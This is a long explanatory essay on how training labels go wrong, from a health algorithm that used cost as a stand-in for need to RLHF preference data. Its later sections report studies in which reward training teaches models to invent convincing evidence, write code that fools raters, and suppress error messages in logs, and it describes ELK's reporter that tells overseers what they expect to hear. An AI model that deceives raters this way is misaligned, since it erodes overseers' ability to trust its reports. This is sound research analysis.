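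An earlier abstract of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), distinguishes a badly chosen label from a mismeasured one. Even if the claims recorded every dollar correctly, the algorithm would still select the wrong patients, because its label was cost rather than need. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) contrasts the algorithm with the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. Oximeters perform worse on Black patients, but they are designed to measure the right quantity, so comparing their accuracy across groups can expose the error. The same comparison made the cost algorithm look fair. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues argue in the playbook that the only way to detect a badly chosen label is for a person to state what the algorithm should predict and test it against that.

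The hospital's enrollment shows no clear sign that doctors corrected the scores. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the software, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said that cost was only one of many inputs to the decision and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. But 19.2% of the patients the hospital enrolled were Black, and random selection at the same rates within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

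Diagnoses of chronic illness are also an imperfect standard, because people who cannot get to a doctor do not get diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. Adding cases identified by blood tests showed that the model had underestimated the risk in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's doctors also missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger than the hospital study found. The laboratory results support the finding without relying on diagnoses, although they too exist only for patients who came in for testing.

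### Retraining on other labels

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, again leaving race out of the inputs. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

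| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Even so, the model trained on chronic conditions captured 41% more chronic illness and 27% less spending than the one trained on total cost. A developer using the industry's usual measure would have rejected the chronic-conditions model as the least accurate of the three.

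The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures concern who would be selected. The study did not follow patients enrolled under a new label to see whether their health improved.

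### Whether cost was the intended quantity

An insurer could object that it wanted to predict cost and the algorithm did. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers use cost as a stand-in for need, while others want to find expensive patients to reduce spending. For an insurer setting premiums or reserves, future spending is the intended quantity, so cost is a valid label. According to the 2019 abstract, cost "is being appropriately optimized" from the private perspective of hospitals and insurers. This fits Messick's view that validity is a property of how a score is used, since the same prediction can be good evidence for setting a budget but poor evidence for choosing patients.

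The objection is weaker for the care programme. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs in order to target help. They also call cost a reasonable choice, because the programme was partly meant to save money. But an insurer saves money only on care that the programme prevents, and they cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer seeking savings would therefore be better served by a label closer to avoidable cost. In the retraining experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of it, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, so total cost was a poor choice even for saving money.

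Need may not be the right target either. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* compared outreach based on predicted risk with outreach based on predicted benefit among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Patients in the benefit-based group made fewer acute care visits. Ranking by benefit tended to find people with a new diagnosis, a refused insurance claim or a new social need, whereas ranking by risk favoured patients with several established conditions, some of whom may have been too ill for the programme to help much. The study was a cohort comparison, so differences between the groups could explain some of the effect. But it suggests that a label based on chronic conditions, though fairer than cost, could still miss the patients who would benefit most.

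### Later work and regulation

On 25 October 2019, the date of the *Science* issue containing the study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In the letter, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, they objected to "relying on historic spending to triage and diagnose current patients". In its statement on the study, UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". That finding was correct, but it did not address the regulators' objection to using cost in the first place.

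The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends that organisations list every algorithm they use and record what each one should predict and what it actually predicts. Regulators could then use the list to decide which algorithms to investigate. The playbook also cites a legal precedent, *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had set minimum heights and weights for its guards. The prison system wanted strong guards but had not tested anyone's strength, and the rule shut out many women.

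Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found similar mismatches elsewhere in medicine. Nearly every American emergency department sorts patients with an index that partly depends on how many resources a nurse expects them to use, and this expected use varies with race and insurance. At one medical centre, doctors and nurses listed critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the index caught these much more often in White patients than in Black patients. Another partner wanted to find people with high blood sugar, but the usual approach treats anyone without a test result as healthy. The partner instead trained a model only on people who had been tested, used it to estimate the risk of those who had not, and planned to send home-testing kits to those at highest risk.

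When developers have no better label, giving a model less information can help, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 predictors, while the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and enrolled more Black patients.

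Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who has good access to care, so a model that uses it tends to favour those patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out a predictor improves estimates of the intended quantity. In the simplest case, after adjusting for the other predictors, the predictor's correlations with the label and with the intended quantity have opposite signs. A developer who has only the label can calculate the first correlation but must assume the sign of the second.

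Others have tried to make checking the choice of label a routine part of audits. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *RISED* (2026), a proposed set of tests for medical software before deployment, requires a measure of need that does not depend on the training label and that a clinician would defend. To pass, the model's ranking of patients must correlate with that measure at 0.70 or more, but failing does not block deployment, because the result depends on which measure the auditor chose. The accompanying software warns users who try to use the training label itself as the measure of need.

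The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own risk models on Medicare patients, using a definition of bias based on the 2019 study, and reported no sign of racial bias. The firm had an obvious interest in that result, but it compared the scores with patients' health, the same comparison that had exposed the fault in Impact Pro.

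## Paid raters choosing between two answers

The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm could compare its label, cost, with diagnoses and blood tests. Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences have no such records, because no laboratory test measures helpfulness. Researchers who doubt the raters' choices have had to examine the raters. They have compared people's repeated ratings, reworded the questions, secretly swapped the answers people chose, and worked out which features of an answer raters prefer.

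### From choices to scores

Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on RLHF, gives two reasons for collecting comparisons. Some requests, such as one for a poem about a goldfish, have no correct answer to check against. People can also tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. In one example, a rater compares "Paris." with an answer adding that Paris has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. We can't tell from this choice whether the rater valued the extra facts or the extra length.

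Reward models turn such choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their scores. If raters prefer the longer Paris answer to the one-word answer 73% of the time, the two scores differ by 1. If raters also prefer a third answer, with a bulleted list of landmarks, to the longer one 73% of the time, the scores might be 0 for the one-word answer, 1 for the longer one and 2 for the bulleted one. The model then predicts that the bulleted answer will beat the one-word answer 88% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 would give the same predictions, because only the differences matter.

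A reward model learns from one choice at a time. Its penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. If it scores the longer answer 1 point higher and the rater picks that answer, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks "Paris.", the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also gives two answers equal scores whenever raters split evenly between them, whether they split because they find the answers equally good, because half of them strongly prefer each answer, or because nobody has a view and everyone guesses.

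### What the method assumes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They say it assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions hold reasonably well when raters agree on what they are judging, have stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views.

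John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that assigning each option a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. One axiom rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert argues that the preferences in RLHF satisfy almost none of these axioms. Raters' preferences drift during labelling and depend on wording and context.

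Most critics of RLHF have focused on how developers combine ratings from people who may disagree because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues ask instead whether raters had preferences to begin with and whether the task captured them.

Even a rater with a clear preference may give a label that misrepresents it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the trained system to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes will prefer the detour. Both want the car to arrive quickly and safely, but they give opposite labels. In a study with human raters, simple interventions changed what people believed about an agent's abilities, and their preferences changed too. The labels therefore depended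 partly on the raters' beliefs about the system, as well as on what they wanted it to do.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and suggest that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to raters and distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from people who scored the same chatbot reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

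| Response | What lies behind it | One rater's scores for the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | Inattention or confusion about the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt |
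| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps still forming | 63 and 85 for agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person |

They recommend that developers discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where raters construct their preferences, repair the task or screen raters where artefacts appear, and train on genuine preferences.

The examples come from PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced to study feedback on controversial and value-laden subjects. Most preference datasets cannot be used to test whether raters are consistent, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person responded to nearly identical prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%.

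That figure overstates the inconsistency, because similar prompts can receive different answers that may deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers, and 44 of those also involved the same model. Scores within these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These counts cover only inconsistent pairs, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

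The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants scored several answers to the same prompt together, so someone might give a stock greeting a high score beside a broken reply and a low score beside a friendlier one. That person might still be consistent when choosing between two answers.

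A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues selected seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

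Averaging removes only some of this variation. For two questions about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the changes almost cancelled out, with average scores of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If those two requests are equivalent, the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, and adding more raters would not remove the difference.

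### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters affect a whole panel's labels. They used three language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each person who had rated at least five prompts in a theme, they divided the variance of those ratings by the average variance of random sets of the same size, drawn from all of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on one theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes.

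People with below-median ratios rated the prompts as 13.19 points more harmful than everyone else. This is the gap between the two groups, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the groups are the same size, removing one would shift the overall mean by half as much, or 6.6 points.

They also report that filtering reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if a majority rated it above 50. Drawing only from consistent raters instead of from everyone changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from inconsistent raters changed 11. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also give no figure for removing half the raters at random, which would presumably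 change some verdicts too.

The ratio may penalise careful raters as well as erratic ones. Prompts on the same theme differ in severity; two about school records had average harm ratings of 28.4 and 51.1. Someone who distinguishes between them will have a higher variance than someone who gives both 100. Strict raters whose scores cluster near the top of the scale may therefore look more consistent, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

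### Consistently measuring the wrong thing

Repeating questions cannot detect a rater who misunderstands the criterion in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a student tells a chatbot about failing an exam, and the developer wants a reply that offers comfort first. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will choose a list of resit dates every time, even if the question is reworded, as long as the new wording doesn't change that interpretation. These choices reflect a genuine preference and pass every consistency test, but they measure informativeness rather than the comfort the developer wanted.

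The other safeguards will miss an error if most raters and the people who wrote the gold items share it, as with the taste for confident answers in the worked example. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency "necessary but not sufficient for validity".

To find such differences, they suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and testing whether particular items work differently across groups. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of a labelling project, while a full study with interviews and group comparisons would add more than 50%. Repeating items reveals which raters answer at random, but finding raters who answer a different question from the one intended requires the full study.

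### Explaining a choice they had not made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their choice. The experiment adapts an older one in which people chose between photographs of faces and then received the one they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred the face in front of them. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

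Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After some choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. In four of each person's 20 trials, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page did not include the other answer or indicate whether the one shown was A or B.

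Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results:

| Justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
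| Gave only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a participant chose an explanation of how Venus became associated with the Devil. The page then displayed a different answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about brightness.

Wu did not ask people to make the same choices again, so the experiment does not measure how stable those choices were. The 91% failure rate does not mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. People had chosen before the swap, and about a third of the justifications still matched the original choice. Some participants may have noticed the change but blamed themselves or the website. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any swap described what had happened.

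Asking raters to explain their labels is a poor way to catch recording errors, because people will often defend a label they did not give. Such errors occur in practice. According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

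### What raters reward

Researchers can look for patterns in raters' choices instead of questioning the raters. Earlier studies mostly tested features that researchers already suspected, such as length and flattery. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds features without a prior list. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes the difference between two answers with a few recurring features. The network learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model then names each feature, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

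They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Paid raters made some of the choices and the public made others, as on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
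| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

Most raters in Community Alignment were politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the −34. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Raters were apparently penalising digressions, but a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

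Voters on LMArena often preferred a chatbot that complied with a request to one that refused, and many of the refused requests were toxic. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise finds that annotations from arena data do not favour more polite or less harmful answers, unlike those in the other datasets it examines. These may well be genuine preferences, but they are not what a developer who wants a safe chatbot means to measure. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a reward model on the result, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its performance on other tests did not suffer.

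In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what PRISM participants said they wanted with what they rewarded. Before using the chatbots, 1,396 people had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of 29,347 answers and estimated how each was related to the scores participants gave, comparing only answers to the same prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a score 1.9 points higher. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

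Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. Perceived factuality had almost no relationship with the count of numbers and names per hundred words, a crude measure of how informative an answer was. Longer answers may contain more useful facts, so these correlations do not prove that raters were fooled. As with tone in the T + B + e model, ratings alone are not enough to distinguish what people value from what misleads them.

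The usual safeguards do not test for such effects. PRISM participants rated answers independently, each in their own conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found some scores hard to reproduce, even among people who had passed attention checks, and those checks do not show whether someone overvalues length. Reward models trained by Movva and colleagues reproduced much of the pattern in the choices on new pairs. Where the data are not public, Lambert notes, outsiders cannot check whether a company's instructions to raters, its data and its chatbot's behaviour match.

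### Easy comparisons and weak preferences

Preference data is easier to defend when one answer is clearly better, because people probably have stable preferences in those cases, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. In PRISM, the best and worst answers to an opening prompt typically differed by 52 points, far more than the 15 points that counted as an inconsistency. But those answers came from models of very different quality, and the pairs in HH-RLHF are harder to separate. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time.

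Inconsistent choices can also carry information. If someone chooses answer A 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model treats this as a modest preference and puts A's score 1.1 above B's. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reading when the rater is weighing real considerations, but reject it when the rater has no preference or when the choice depends on wording or on the order of the answers. More elaborate models can give each rater or item its own error rate, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the different kinds of response need different remedies, not just extra parameters.

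The damage from non-attitudes depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose raters with a view choose the better answer 75% of the time, but 40% of labels come from people without one. If those people guess at random, the better answer wins 65% of comparisons. Its lead in score falls from 1.1 to 0.6, but the order is still right, and more labels will make the estimate more precise. If those people instead choose the longer answer, and the worse answer is longer, the better answer wins only 45%. The scores are then in the wrong order, and more labels will only make that order look more certain. The link between length and ratings in PRISM makes it plausible that people without a preference choose this way, although Chen and colleagues did not test whether they rely on length more than others do.

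Filtering can also remove people whose views are unusual but real. In Community Alignment, most raters prefer bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. A company would lose many of the people who prefer paragraphs if it dismissed raters for disagreeing with the majority, but it would keep those with stable tastes if it instead tested whether raters agreed with their own earlier choices. The PluriHarms filter compares raters with themselves, but it would still make the panel stricter, because the raters it removes see less harm on average.

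Telling a minority taste from noise takes more data than most raters provide. Chen and colleagues found that people differ in stable ways in how much they reward length, but a typical participant had six conversations, too few to estimate their taste well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities, and people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones.

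Some people also change their minds for good reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked members of the public to decide hypothetically who should receive a kidney, and found that their choices shifted over several days. The choices alone could not explain why, so the paper recommends collecting other evidence, including people's reasons. Wu's experiment suggests that those reasons shouldn't be taken at face value, but they still carry some information. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 choices in Community Alignment with the raters' written explanations. The explanation matched at least one feature that their method had found in the pair in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random.

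## Raters judging answers they cannot check

Researchers have no answer key for helpfulness, but they can count raters' mistakes on questions that have right answers, such as whether a program works or what happens in a story. Raters make many mistakes when they lack the time or information to check an answer. A model trained on their approval can then be rewarded as much for an answer that only looks right as for a correct one.

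### A reading task and a programming task

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem had an average of 34 unit tests, which run the program on one input and check the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

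Wen and colleagues recruited skilled raters. For the reading task, they hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, gave each ten practice items, and kept 35, dropping those who made too many mistakes or simply agreed with the model. These raters could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, the researchers kept 10 of 20 computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

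Collecting these raters' verdicts throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained the models on substitutes. They trained one reading model with a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For programming, raters in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different raters' verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

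### Approval rose and correctness did not

In all three training runs, raters approved more outputs afterwards, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, LMArena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
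| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

The raters did not become lazy either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task whether or not the model had been trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of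 the APPS tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem. On the reading task, however, the control reward did not depend on the model's argument. The model's explanations remained unconvincing, and many raters marked themselves unsure, which did not count as approval. The smaller increase in false approvals may therefore be due as much to poor arguments as to honest ones. The programming control is stronger evidence, because raters there became both more confident and better calibrated.

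### Whether the model had enough of the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading models could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The software cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its usual length during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with LMArena votes, the resulting models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

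They then gave the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with staying near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely exceeded chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the models learned so little about the right answers, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy slipped in the original run, since changing the model and the prompts was enough to stop the decline.

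Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters cannot check long documents either. But their paper had not mentioned these limits and had presented the training as standard practice. A company that found its model was reading a tenth of each document would probably treat this as a bug. The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, at least for reading tasks. It also reports shortened problem descriptions in about a third of the programming prompts but includes no rerun of that experiment.

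The human results are harder to dismiss. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the study with raters, so we don't know how often people would approve the wrong answers a properly trained model still gives. The original raters did have the whole passage, but they approved about 70% of one model's wrong answers because three minutes was too short to check them.

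### What more raters would add

Most of the usual safeguards would not have revealed the problem. Wen and colleagues do not say whether the raters could confer, but keeping them apart would not have given them more time to read. The programming raters agreed moderately well with one another. All the raters had passed an audit against trustworthy reference answers, but only on ten practice items. In the main study, they made more errors on the trained models' outputs, so their accuracy on earlier outputs was a poor guide to their accuracy on later ones. Carry-forward does not strictly apply, because the raters' verdicts never became training labels. The researchers found the problem by comparing the verdicts with answers that had taken far more time to establish.

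As in the jury example, a larger panel does worse when most raters are wrong. Individual raters approved 47% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on LMArena votes and 70% afterward. If five raters voted on each wrong answer and erred independently at those rates, the majority would approve 44% before training and 84% afterward. Real raters would not err independently, because they all read the same invented statistic and run out of time before reaching the part of the passage that contradicts it. They share an error, as in the worked example, but here it comes from missing information instead of a taste for confident answers. Better-trained or more consistent raters would still lack that information. Unlimited time might provide it, but would be too expensive for most labels.

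### A log file with the errors left out

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally or add a short instruction that discards any error message. With errors discarded, a failed installation leaves the same log as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

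Suppose a rater who sees such a log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The comparison of outcomes below uses values from one of Lang and colleagues' simulations.

| Outcome | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
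| Assistant stops after drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |

The rater values an ambiguous log at the average of the true values of the outcomes that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Here that is (−5 + 1) / 2 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, running the installation normally has an average true value of 3.5, and the rater also values it at 3.5 on average. Hiding errors has an average true value of only 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide its errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors, judges consistently and suspects that one may have occurred.

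These labels would pass every check, as in the worked example, because all raters with this log and these beliefs would give −2. An expert who wrote the gold items from the log would also give −2.

More suspicion would help in this case. Once the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure, the assistant no longer gains by hiding failures. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose that CUDA would install successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice and is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater can at least see from an open failure that nothing was hidden.

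Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the model looks better than it would under the truly optimal behaviour and raters overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the model gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, and RLHF's optimal behaviour differs from the truly optimal one, the model must show at least one of the two. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the failure doesn't depend on careless raters or too little data.

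Lang and colleagues simulated training that corrects for what raters cannot see, assuming the developer knows the rater's exact beliefs. In three of four cases, the corrected training found the best behaviour where ordinary training had failed, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the first CUDA example, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error, so the developer can infer only the average value of these two possibilities from the rater's choices. If the rater thinks them equally likely, true values of 11 and 11 lead to the same choices as values of 1 and 21. A training method that settles on the second pair will reward suppressing errors. Where no such ambiguity exists, Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small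 mistakes in the values the method learns.

### Asking the model what it knows

In the CUDA example, the assistant has information about the installation that the rater lacks, so the rater could ask it what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether developers could train a model to answer such questions honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera would show under a given plan, and it carries out plans whose predicted footage people like. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage accurately, the AI would presumably have to represent the tampering internally.

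The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the model's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be certain of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The "direct translator" reports what the model has computed about the diamond, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

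| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and the footage shows it | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen in plain view | No | No |
| Replaced by a fake that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, where both reporters have the same error, so even careful labelling gives no reason to select the honest one. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has a lower error than the honest reporter because it reproduces their mistakes.

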